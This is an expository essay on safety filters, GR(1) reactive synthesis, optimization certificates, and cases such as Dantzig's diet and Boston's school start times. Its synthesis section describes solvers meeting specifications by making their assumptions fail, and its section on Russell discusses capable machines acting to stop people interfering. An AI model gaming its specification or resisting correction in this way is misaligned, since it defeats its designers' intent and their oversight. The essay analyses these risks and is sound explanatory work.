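The filter applies the safe input closest to the proposed one. Because the constraint is linear in $u$, finding that input is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve very fast. When the state is 1, any input up to 0.5 is safe, so the filter leaves a proposed input of 0.4 unchanged. At 1.8 the highest safe input is −0.7, so the filter replaces 0.4 with −0.7, and the state still rises, but more slowly. At 2, the only safe input is full cooling. The designer sets how early the filter intervenes by choosing $\alpha$. With $\alpha(h)=5h$, the highest permitted input at 1.8 would be 0.1 instead of −0.7.

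The filter needs no information about the production controller's objective or inner workings. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of filters to this independence, which lets engineers use high-performing controllers that nobody has certified, such as neural networks trained by trial and error. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can hold the plant in a safe set, and a rule for replacing unsafe actions. If the plant starts in that set, it stays there, by the same reasoning that establishes recursive feasibility in model predictive control.

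*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combines the safety condition with a performance goal in a single quadratic program intended for cars. Researchers have since used barrier functions on quadrotors, groups of robots and robots that walk across stepping stones.

The difficult part is finding $h$. Suppose a designer uses the vessel's limit and sets $h=3-x$. The condition is then $u\le 3-1.5x$. At $x=2.5$ this permits an input of −0.75, although even full cooling can no longer stop the temperature from rising. At $x=2.8$ it requires an input of −1.2 or less, which the cooling system cannot deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. The function $3-x$ is not a control barrier function for this plant because it does not account for the limit on cooling. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier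 Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify, for linear plants, a region where the program always has a solution. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a valid barrier can certify at most the full safe set, which is what reachability analysis computes. A designer using the barrier method must therefore still find a safe set, or a good part of one.

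Even a correct safety filter can stop a plant from doing its job. If a robot drives straight towards a goal behind a round pillar, the smallest safe change to "forward" directly in front of the pillar is "stop", so the robot may stay there permanently. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that with an obstacle in the middle of the safe set, the best possible result is a single resting point of this kind that is unstable, so a small nudge frees the robot. Other combinations of controller and barrier create several resting points, some of which attract the robot from nearby.

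Computer scientists distinguish *safety*, which means that nothing bad happens, from *liveness*, which means that something good eventually happens. The robot at the pillar is safe but makes no progress, and the filter's proof covers only safety.

### Programs computed from a specification

*Reactive synthesis* handles safety and liveness together. It began with a problem posed by the logician Alonzo Church: given a circuit's inputs and outputs and a logical description of how it should behave, construct a circuit that satisfies the description whatever inputs arrive. In his talk *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006), one of the field's founders, motivated the approach by asking why anyone should verify a program afterwards if a computer can construct one that is correct from the start.

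These specifications are usually written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. $G\,p$ means that $p$ always holds, $F\,p$ that it eventually holds, and $GF\,p$ that it holds infinitely often, so $G(\text{request}\to F\,\text{grant})$ means that every request eventually receives a grant. The solver treats the problem as an endless game in which the *environment* chooses the inputs and the *system* responds with outputs. The environment includes everything outside the controller, such as the weather, other machines and people. A specification is *realizable* if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever inputs the environment chooses.

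*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) showed that the worst-case time for the general synthesis problem grows doubly exponentially, roughly as $2^{2^n}$ for a formula of length $n$. That is about four billion for $n=5$, and for $n=9$ it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), this result made synthesis look hopeless and discouraged many practitioners from trying it on any sizeable system.

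Bloem and colleagues restricted the formulas to a class called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1:

$$(GF\,p_1\wedge\dots\wedge GF\,p_m)\;\to\;(GF\,q_1\wedge\dots\wedge GF\,q_n)$$

The $p$'s are *assumptions* about the environment and the $q$'s are *guarantees* by the system. If the environment keeps fulfilling every assumption, the system must keep fulfilling every guarantee. Designers can also add rules about which single steps each side may take. Solving such a game takes on the order of $mnN^2$ operations on sets of states, where $N$ is the number of states. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) calls GR(1) the largest part of the logic with a known polynomial method, but adds that $N$ is exponential in the number of variables. Thirty on/off variables give about a billion states. This is the grid problem again, although compact ways of storing sets of states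 often let the solver avoid listing states one by one.

Their main test case was a hardware bus, the connection that the parts of a chip share to exchange data. In ARM's AMBA AHB design, several *masters*, such as processors, compete for the bus, and an *arbiter* decides who gets it. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015), which adopted the arbiter as a benchmark, lists the specification's requirements. The arbiter must never give the bus to two masters at once, must answer every request that a master doesn't eventually withdraw, and must handle both single transfers and bursts of several. Before the bus arbiter, researchers had synthesized only toy examples such as lift and traffic light controllers.

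The bus arbiter showed that synthesis could handle a modest but real industrial design. But *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) reports that the size of the synthesized arbiter and the time needed to compute it climb steeply with the number of masters, unlike with manual designs. Researchers are still trying to make synthesis scale. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) presents a method that builds a controller for a large plant by solving smaller problems on parts of it.

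*Natural Synthesis* (2026) instead gives the specification to a large reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before it answers. These models outperform the specialized synthesis tools, but their circuits don't come with a proof, so another program has to check each circuit against the specification. Unlike the older solvers, these models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they contain a great deal of information about people.

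### Winning by making the assumption false

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its first half is false, so a solver can satisfy a GR(1) specification by making that half false, without doing anything the designer intended.

Suppose a controller opens and closes a hatch and sends a robot to carry samples from the hatch to a laboratory. A technician puts the samples in, which is possible only while the hatch is open. If the technician stopped coming, no controller could keep delivering samples, so the designer includes an assumption:

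$$GF\,\text{load}\;\to\;GF\,\text{deliver}$$

A specification might require a robot to keep delivering samples as long as a technician keeps loading them. The controller can satisfy this by opening the hatch, waiting for a sample, delivering it and starting again. It can also satisfy it by never opening the hatch. The technician then never loads anything, so the condition is not met and the specification holds even though the robot never moves. Checking the finished controller against the specification wouldn't reveal this problem.

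The designer might add a guarantee that the hatch opens again and again:

$$GF\,\text{load}\;\to\;(GF\,\text{deliver}\wedge GF\,\text{open})$$

Adding the new guarantee to the right side of the implication has no effect, because the left side is still false with the hatch shut, and the controller then doesn't have to satisfy anything on the right. A rule about single steps, such as never keeping the hatch closed for more than ten steps in a row, does work because GR(1) solvers apply a *strict* reading of the implication. Under this reading, the system must follow its own step rules for as long as the environment follows its rules.

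Bloem and colleagues show why the strict reading matters with an example that uses two on/off signals. The environment must keep $x$ on, and the assumption is that $x$ and $y$ are equal again and again. The system must keep $y$ equal to $x$ but also turn $y$ off again and again, which is impossible while $x$ stays on. Under the ordinary reading of "if … then", the system can still satisfy the specification by always keeping $y$ off. This breaks the rule that $y$ must equal $x$, but it also makes the assumption fail, so the broken rule doesn't count. Under the strict reading, the solver reports that the specification is unrealizable, which the designer needs to know. But the strict reading protects only the step rules, and a controller that keeps the hatch shut breaks none of those in the original specification.

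*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrated the problem using a standard solver called slugs. In its example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so they can only change rows through the middle column. The obstacle could block that column forever, so the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners.

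A sensible strategy would be for the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass and then go through. Under the controller produced by the synthesis tool slugs, the robot let the obstacle pass to the upper row, then moved to the lower left corner, which the obstacle had to visit, and stayed there. If the obstacle didn't set off at once, the robot parked in the middle passage instead. Either way, the obstacle could no longer reach both its corners, so the assumption that it would do so failed and the robot met its specification. On the larger mazes in this benchmark, the standard algorithm always returned a strategy that blocked the obstacle.

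Majumdar and colleagues fixed this by requiring the strategy to be *non-conflicting*, which means that after any sequence of moves the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its assumptions. A strategy that keeps the hatch closed forever fails this test because the technician can no longer load samples. The researchers had to change the algorithm because adding another GR(1) formula can't enforce this requirement. A formula is checked against one course of events at a time, but the requirement concerns which courses of events remain possible.

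Their algorithm has the same theoretical complexity as the standard one, but on the mazes it was about ten times slower and produced much larger controllers. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard solver took 21 seconds and returned a blocking strategy with 64 states, while the new algorithm took 201 seconds and returned a cooperative strategy with 5,799 states. Part of the difference arises because blocking the obstacle is easier than working around it. When the researchers let the obstacle jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard solver's strategy for the same maze grew to 3,926 states.

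The repair preserves only what the environment can do in the model. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before it can move to the upper right. If the model leaves out the battery, the "non-conflicting" robot may block the obstacle's way. Similarly, a hatch that opens for a tenth of a second at a time would pass the test if the model allowed the technician to load a sample that quickly.

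This kind of flaw is also common outside textbook examples. Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016) and found that many allowed a controller to win by making the specification's assumptions fail. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize controllers that don't exploit the flaw even when the specification permits it.

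An environment may also break an assumption on its own. If an ordinary GR(1) controller has ten assumptions and even one fails, the controller has no liveness obligations left. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) proposes computing a separate strategy in advance for every combination of assumptions that might hold (1,024 strategies for ten assumptions) and choosing among the strategies according to how the environment behaves.

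None of these failures involves deception. The solver that shuts the hatch searches for a strategy that makes the formula true, and shutting the hatch is one. It has no model of the designer, the technician's wishes or anyone who might inspect the result. Neither leaving out models of people, as Kumar and Garrabrant propose, nor a correct proof makes the formula match what the designer meant. If anything, a solver without such models has less information about the designer's intent, since nearly anyone could guess that a delivery robot is meant to make deliveries.

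### Auditing what the solver produced

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Realizability Is Not Enough* while synthesizing *supervisors*, programs that choose a robot's next action based on whether earlier ones succeeded or failed. In one simulated task, a robot had to move around, pick things up and deliver them. No supervisor can get anything delivered if every action fails forever, so the specification needed an assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

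The researchers' first specification was unrealizable. The supervisor had to log each failed move, and no move was under way during the logging step, which was enough to satisfy the assumption about the environment. Every move could therefore fail without violating that assumption. The researchers then added a *pending* flag that stays on from the first attempt at an action until that action succeeds, so the logging step no longer satisfied the assumption.

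The 44 trials varied how the problem was encoded and the order in which the variables were declared. The specification became realizable in every trial, but each resulting strategy could reach a point from which it would never finish the delivery. In one strategy, the robot keeps trying to put an object down and never again tries to move. Because the move is never attempted, it can't succeed, so its flag stays on forever. The assumption therefore fails, and the supervisor no longer has to deliver anything. In targeted trials, the researchers added a guarantee that the supervisor must keep retrying pending actions. This didn't change the strategy, for the same reason that the extra guarantee about the hatch had no effect.

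An automatic audit of the finished strategy caught the fault, which neither the size of the problem nor the solving time had clearly indicated. The strategy is a finite graph of states, and the audit checks it for loops from which no path leads to the goal. If it finds one, the software does not build the controller.

A check on the specification alone was less reliable. It correctly flagged the faulty versions, but it also flagged five delivery specifications whose supervisors passed the audit. These five warnings arose because one set of assumptions referred to the present step instead of the next. When the researchers rewrote those assumptions in an equivalent form, the warnings disappeared and the strategies stayed the same.

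Conner and colleagues recommend a version that requires the supervisor to repeatedly either reach the goal or meet a failed attempt, without assuming that attempts eventually succeed. It passed the audit in every domain they tried, and they used it to fly a small quadcopter. Its guarantee is weaker, since the robot must reach its goal only if the failures eventually stop.

The auditor works because designers give it a separate, simple label, such as "finished", for what they wanted the robot to achieve. It also helps that nothing in the solver favored traps an auditor would miss, an advantage Kumar and Garrabrant claim for systems without human models. But the auditor has to check the whole strategy, and the largest one in these experiments had 677 states.

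## Operations research: formulating, certifying and reformulating a plan

Conner and colleagues wrote a separate program to audit their robot's strategies. For a large class of planning problems, an audit requires only multiplication and addition, however complicated the solver is. It can prove that no permitted plan beats the solver's, but not that people will want the plan. In operations research, people have often found out whether they wanted a plan by looking at it.

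### A week's production as a linear program

Suppose a paint factory must decide how much exterior and interior paint to make this week. A tonne of exterior paint earns $3,000 and a tonne of interior paint $2,000. The tanks hold 4 tonnes altogether. The factory has 6 kilograms of pigment, and exterior paint needs 1 kilogram per tonne while interior paint needs 3. Customers will buy at most 3 tonnes of exterior paint. With $x$ and $y$ for the tonnes of exterior and interior paint, and profit in thousands of dollars, the problem is

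$$\max\; 3x+2y\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 4,\quad x+3y\le 6,\quad x\le 3,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

This is a *linear program* because the objective and every constraint only multiply the variables by fixed numbers and add the results. The program also contains the plant model, in the figures that predict how much tank space and pigment each tonne will use.

The permitted plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). If a problem like this has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner. The *simplex method*, which the mathematician George Dantzig developed in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the objective improves. Here it can go from (0, 0) to (3, 0), worth 9, and then to (3, 1), worth 11, where it stops.

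The factory's manager may not trust the method, or whoever programmed it. But she can double the first constraint and add the third:

$$2(x+y)+x\;\le\;2\cdot 4+3\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 3x+2y\;\le\;11.$$

Every permitted plan therefore earns at most 11, and the plan (3, 1) earns exactly 11. The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 are a *certificate* of this. The manager has to check that the plan respects the limits, no multiplier is negative and the sum is correct, but doesn't need to know how the solver found the multipliers.

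The same method works at any size. Write the problem as maximizing $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax\le b$ and $x\ge 0$, with one row of $A$ for each constraint. If no multiplier in the list $\lambda$ is negative and $A^\top\lambda\ge c$, then every permitted plan satisfies

$$c^\top x\;\le\;\lambda^\top A x\;\le\;\lambda^\top b.$$

Finding the multipliers that give the lowest ceiling $\lambda^\top b$ is itself a linear program, called the *dual*. Whenever a best plan exists, the lowest ceiling equals that plan's value, so a certificate of its optimality also exists. If no plan can satisfy all the constraints, some set of multipliers combines them into a contradiction such as $0\ge 1$.

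The multipliers also work roughly as prices. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* says each one represents "in some sense" the cost of having its constraint in the model. If customers would buy a fourth tonne of exterior paint, profit would rise by 1, which is the multiplier on that limit. The multiplier on tank space is 2, and losing a tonne of space would reduce profit by 2. But an extra tonne of space would add nothing to profit, because the factory has no pigment left to fill it.

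### Whole numbers and checkable logs

Buses and flight crews come in whole numbers. A linear program whose variables must all be whole numbers is an *integer program*, and one where only some must be is a *mixed-integer program*.

Suppose the factory makes paint in one-tonne batches and customers now want at most 2.5 tonnes of exterior paint. If the factory could make any amount, the best plan would be 2.5 tonnes of exterior and 1.17 tonnes of interior paint, worth 9.83. With whole batches, the best plan is two of exterior and one of interior, worth 8. A solver that has found this plan, but has proved only that no plan is worth more than 9.83, reports an *optimality gap* of 1.83. Planners often stop a solver before the gap reaches zero, which leaves them with a plan and a proven limit on how much better any other plan could be.

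Closing this gap takes one more proof rule, rounding. Since $x$ is a whole number and at most 2.5, it is at most 2. Adding two-thirds of the pigment constraint to seven-thirds of $x\le 2$ gives $3x+2y\le 8.67$. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 8.

Solvers also split problems into cases. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, give a small example:

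$$2x+3y\ge 1,\qquad 3x-4y\le 2,\qquad -x+6y\le 3.$$

Fractional values such as $x=0$, $y=\tfrac13$ satisfy all three constraints, but no pair of whole numbers does. A whole number $x$ is either at most 0 or at least 1. If $x\le 0$, then $y\le 0$ breaks the first constraint and $y\ge 1$ breaks the third. If $x\ge 1$, the second constraint requires $y\ge\tfrac14$, so $y\ge 1$ because $y$ is a whole number. But the second and third constraints together require $14y\le 11$, which contradicts $y\ge 1$.

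A large problem can need millions of such cases, and a short proof may not exist. The solvers are also hard to trust because they run to several hundred thousand lines of code, most use rounded decimals, and they occasionally return wrong answers. Cheung and colleagues mention that this has happened, for example, in circuit verification, where engineers use solvers to look for faults in chip designs. Many users can only check an answer by running several solvers and seeing whether the results agree.

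Cheung and colleagues had the solver write a log. Each line gives a constraint and the step that justifies it, which may be adding up earlier lines, rounding one, assuming a case, or merging two cases that led to the same result. A short program can check the log from top to bottom without any information about how the solver searches. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that researchers certify individual answers rather than the solver because formally proving such a large program correct is unrealistic, while checking a single answer needs only simple logic.

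Writing the logs takes time and disk space. On 107 test problems, an exact-arithmetic version of the solver SCIP finished 77 within an hour. The version that wrote logs finished 53, partly because it supported fewer search techniques and partly because some logs reached the 10-gigabyte limit. On the 39 easier problems that both versions finished, the average time rose from 23 to 48 seconds. Checking a log took about 12 seconds, much less time than finding the answer. A program shrank one 10-gigabyte log to 8 kilobytes by removing the lines that the proof didn't need.

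The checker is itself a program, and somebody has to define which logs it should accept. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) supplies a formal definition of a valid log. But no checker can verify that the log describes the intended problem. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) used these logs to settle cases of a conjecture about families of sets, and warns that a valid log proves something only about the problem written at the top of the file. A programming error can make that problem differ from the one the mathematicians had in mind. Mathematicians can at least compare it with an exact statement of the conjecture, whereas somebody planning a diet has no exact statement to use.

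### Dantzig's diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler estimated the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy for a year, using nine nutritional requirements and 77 foods. He had no method for finding the exact minimum. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days solving his problem with the simplex method. The answer was $39.69 a year, only 24 cents less than Stigler's estimate.

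Professional dieticians' cheapest diets cost two or three times as much as Stigler's because they allowed for taste, variety and custom. Stigler knew that his diet left these out and recommended it to nobody. Dantzig was less cautious and put himself on a computed diet. He described what happened in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes at length.

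In the early 1950s, when Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. To avoid hunger, he made his objective to maximize the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's computer and told his wife, Anne, that from that evening he would eat whatever diet it calculated.

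The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The following morning he tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes, and said that this was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

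The third menu called for two pounds of bran a day. After George Dantzig limited bran, the fourth menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. Anne Dantzig then ended the experiment. She used some good ideas from the menus to make her own diet for him, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

A certificate would have confirmed every one of these menus as optimal, including the one with the vinegar. The vinegar came from a wrong number in the data, a kind of error covered in the next section. The salt limit was missing because the doctor thought it too obvious to write down. Dantzig limited bran when the problem was something in its composition, so the solver switched to a food with a similar composition. A limit on whatever the two foods had in common might have dealt with both.

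The strange menus also have a mathematical cause. A diet at a corner has no more foods than there are constraints, not counting foods at their own upper limits. With nine requirements, the cheapest diet needs at most nine of Stigler's 77 foods, often with large amounts of some of them. Each limit that Dantzig added cut off one corner, and the solver returned another.

Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson had thought the idea crazy, because people in their field computed plans for others to follow, not for themselves. But Dantzig's mistakes were so easy to find because he designed the objective and ran the program, then had to follow the plan himself and drink the bouillon.

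### Boston's school bells

The people who wrote the objective for setting Boston's school start times were not the ones who would have to get up earlier. The city's public schools had wanted to change their start times for decades, but busing made the change expensive. One bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start far enough apart, so a badly chosen timetable needs many more buses.

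Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won a competition held by Boston Public Schools for a better way to plan its bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes their algorithm, which assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns a bus to each route. In the summer of 2017, the algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7%. The new routes save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, according to law professor Ellen Goodman's 2019 essay in The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*.

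The team then worked on the start times. The district wanted high schools to start later, because teenagers sleep late, and wanted young children to get home before dark. It also wanted to protect special education, share the convenient start times fairly among racial groups, and spend no more than before. The Associated Press (2017) reported that under the plan more than 94% of pupils in grades 7 to 12 would start at 8 a.m. or later, up from 27%. About 54% of pupils in each major racial group would start between 8 and 9, the most popular slot. Under the old timetable, the highest share of any group in that slot was 39%, among white pupils. Goodman puts the possible savings at up to $15 million.

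The school committee approved the change unanimously in December 2017, and families then saw the new times. The plan would change 84% of the schools' start times. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15, and some parents would have to juggle three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters at a committee meeting carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Two weeks after the vote, the district withdrew the plan but kept using the bus routes. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017) quotes superintendent Tommy Chang, who wrote that the changes "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

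The district had consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff beforehand, partly through 17 public meetings. But those consultations hadn't made clear how the new times would affect people's own mornings. After the times were announced, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) noted that the district didn't offer to rerun the program for a single school.

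What families objected to most was the size of the change. A timetable can score well on sleep, daylight, fairness and cost while moving a school by more than two hours. An operations researcher can discourage that with one more term,

$$\mu\sum_{s} n_s\,\bigl|t_s-t_s^{\text{old}}\bigr|,$$

where $n_s$ is the number of pupils at school $s$, $t_s$ its new start time, $t_s^{\text{old}}$ its old one and $\mu$ the price of moving one pupil by one minute. Controllers in refineries have a similar penalty for moving a valve. Alternatively, the planner can forbid any move of more than an hour. Goodman thinks that a rerun with more weight on stability might have won more support, at the cost of some fairness. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have limited extreme cases, such as schools that would have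 closed for the day at 1:30 p.m.

It is less clear that the protest exposed a mistake. Ito had signed a newspaper article against the plan but had second thoughts after meeting the team, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, though white families make up only about 15% of the school system. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to adjust.

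The fairness figures can also be read in more than one way. Under the old timetable, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., against 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017). The plan would have closed the gap by raising the share to just under half of every group. That was a real fault, but the timetable the district went back to after public opposition may have been worse. The district's own superintendent said the old timetable contained "institutional inequities", as WHDH's *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times Amid Pushback* reported.

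Delarue and Martin tried again in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. California had passed a law requiring later starts, and the city's 133 schools started at as many as 18 different times. UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* explains that this time they replaced the detailed bus calculation with a rougher one that took tens of seconds instead of half an hour. Officials could then tick constraints in a spreadsheet, see which schedules were possible, and change their minds. They looked through thousands of schedules that were good enough on cost and chose one with three start times, which saves more than $5 million a year.

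A survey a year later covered about 27,000 parents and staff, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, and a majority of the elementary school respondents approved of the change. The comparison with Boston is imperfect because San Francisco had to obey the new law, and its pupils were learning from home when the district chose the schedule, so families had no settled routine to lose.

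Still, seeing the options first probably helped. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a Georgia Tech talk about redrawing San Francisco's school zones, points out that planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any workable map. A paper of the same title on the same problem adds that the constraints people ideally want often leave no solution, so they have to discover which ones they are willing to relax.

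### Choosing a compromise after seeing it

Weights are an awkward way to state a compromise. Suppose the paint factory also wants to please its interior-paint customers, and adds a bonus of $w$ to the objective for each tonne of interior paint. For any $w$ below 7, the best plan stays at (3, 1). Above 7 it jumps to (0, 2), and the factory makes no exterior paint. A manager might prefer 1.5 tonnes of each. That plan is reasonable, since the factory couldn't earn more without making less interior paint, but no value of $w$ makes it the single best plan.

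A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no goal can improve without another getting worse. Such plans form the *Pareto surface*. Some planning software computes a sample of them and then lets people choose. Hospitals use this software for radiotherapy, where a program sets the beams to give the tumour a high dose and the organs around it a low one. These aims conflict, and the doctor's written prescription may not settle how to balance them. Usually a specialist planner looks for a compromise, often by trial and error with the weights, and the doctor first sees the doses when the plan is nearly finished.

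In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) let physicians choose the balance between treatment objectives. They used the cases of 12 brain tumour patients and 10 prostate cancer patients whom a Boston hospital had already treated. For each patient, software computed a set of plans that weighted the objectives differently, with up to about four plans per objective. The physician then had a slider for each objective, on average 9 for a prostate case and 15 for a brain case. Moving a slider blended the stored plans and immediately changed the dose map.

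The physicians' plans were about as good as the ones the patients had received, but they made different trade-offs. Their prostate plans spared the rectum and bladder more but covered less of the safety margin around the target. Their brain plans gave higher doses to both the tumour and the brainstem.

Two weeks later the physicians compared the plans without knowing which were their own. They preferred the hospital's original in 12 cases and their own in 5, with no preference in the other 5. A second physician, who had planned none of the prostate cases, favoured the physicians' versions by 5 to 3. With so few patients, these preferences could easily be due to chance. But they suggest that a person's choice at the sliders is an unreliable guide to what they want, since it can change within two weeks.

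After some practice, physicians spent about 7 minutes on a prostate plan, the same as under the usual procedure, and about 15 minutes on a brain plan, compared with an estimated 20 to 25. The specialist planners no longer had to search for a compromise, which saved them roughly 10 minutes on a prostate case and 45 on a brain case. The figures for the usual procedure came largely from interviews with staff.

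The hospital's original plans were also made with trade-off software, so Müller and colleagues tested who should operate the sliders, not whether sliders beat fixed weights. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) made that second comparison for 20 patients with head and neck cancer in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*. Novices with trade-off software needed about 43 minutes of hands-on work per plan, against roughly 205 for conventional planning. Their plans also gave a lower dose to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour. The two groups used different planning systems, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

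*A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that the results of exploring trade-offs vary appreciably with the physician's experience. The Pareto surface covers only the goals that someone entered into the software. *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery* acknowledges that its cost function represents two common measures of plan quality only indirectly, so its plans may not be Pareto optimal by those measures. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) set out to compute hundreds of plans while the patient waits for treatment.

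### Russell's objection and a reply from practice

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) uses "standard model" to describe the arrangement in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He sees it well beyond AI: "Control theorists minimize cost functions, operations researchers maximize rewards". He credits the standard model with great achievements but thinks that building machines around fixed objectives is a mistake in principle.

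Russell starts from the fact that people can't write down everything they care about. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective can therefore do harm while working as designed, and a more capable machine can do more harm. A very capable one might also act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell would keep the standard model only as a special case, for tasks where it is reasonable to think that people can state all the relevant objectives completely and correctly.

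Otherwise he wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from what people do and say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine assigns a plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the people it serves and a 20% chance of leaving them worse off by 20. The average is 4, so a machine that maximizes the average goes ahead. If it can ask first, and drops the plan when people object, the expected value rises to 8. The machine therefore does better by waiting for an answer, and for the same reason it has no incentive to resist being switched off. Russell notes that if no further evidence could ever arrive, the uncertain machine would behave exactly like one with a fixed, averaged objective. The benefit therefore depends on the machine receiving information about preferences while it is running.

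In operations research, that information also flows, but it goes to the people who edit the problem. Dantzig learned that brine is undrinkable and typed a limit into RAND's computer, which received the limit but not the reason for it. The objective was fixed during each run, but the people and the solver together were not committed to any fixed objective.

The cases support Russell's premise. Dantzig's and Boston's objectives were incomplete, and the radiotherapy prescriptions left conflicts that physicians could settle only after seeing the doses. None of these tasks fits Russell's special case, yet the harm was slight, with a mouthful of salt water for Dantzig and two weeks of uproar in Boston. This was mostly because the solver's output was a document, which had no effect until people acted on it. Someone had to cook Dantzig's menu, Boston published its timetable nine months before it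 was due to take effect, and a physician approves a radiation plan before treatment starts. Boston's program could set school start times, but it could not influence a petition or a committee vote.

Under Russell's alternative, a machine learns what people want from their reactions. It therefore needs a model of the people evaluating it, which brings the risk that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. The solvers in Boston and at RAND had no such model, so repeated repair carried only the weaker risk that faults nobody noticed would stay in the plan.

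It is hard to tell from stories like these how many faults go unnoticed, because they are about faults that somebody noticed. Boston also had a fault that was harder to notice. In 2013 the city approved a different algorithm, meant to make access to good schools more equal, which gives each family a list of schools to choose from based on where they live and on the schools' test scores. It had been running for several years when researchers at Northeastern University found that it had "diminished integration", as Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found* reported. Good schools were so unevenly spread across the city that no list of nearby ones could give poorer neighbourhoods equal access. Unlike the problem with a 7:15 start, which any parent could see, this fault showed up only when researchers compared families across the city.

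## When the plant differs from its model

The 500 gallons of vinegar on Dantzig's first menu came from one misleading entry in his data. Someone choosing foods by hand would probably never have noticed it, but the solver, which searched for whatever scored best, found it on the first run.

*Model mismatch* is the difference between what the plant model predicts and what the plant does. Every model has some, and optimization makes it matter more. The plan that is optimal according to the model usually lies on a constraint, so a small error can make the plant violate it. A search through many plans also tends to pick those whose performance the model overestimates.

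### A correct proof about a different reactor

In the model, the reactor of the earlier sections obeys $x_{\text{next}}=1.5x+u$, and full cooling ($u=-1$) holds it at 2.0 indefinitely. Suppose the true coefficient is 1.6. Under full cooling the state then goes

$$2.0\;\to\;2.2\;\to\;2.52\;\to\;3.03$$

and passes the vessel's limit of 3 on the third step. The proof that 2.0 is safe contains no mistake, but it is about a reactor with a coefficient of 1.5.

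The controller measures the state after every step, so the error is visible as soon as the reading is 2.2, but by then the cooling is at full power. To meet the production objective, the controller had moved the reactor to the one place where it had no spare cooling. At a target of 1.0, the same error would have been harmless, because holding the reactor there takes 0.6 units of cooling instead of 0.5.

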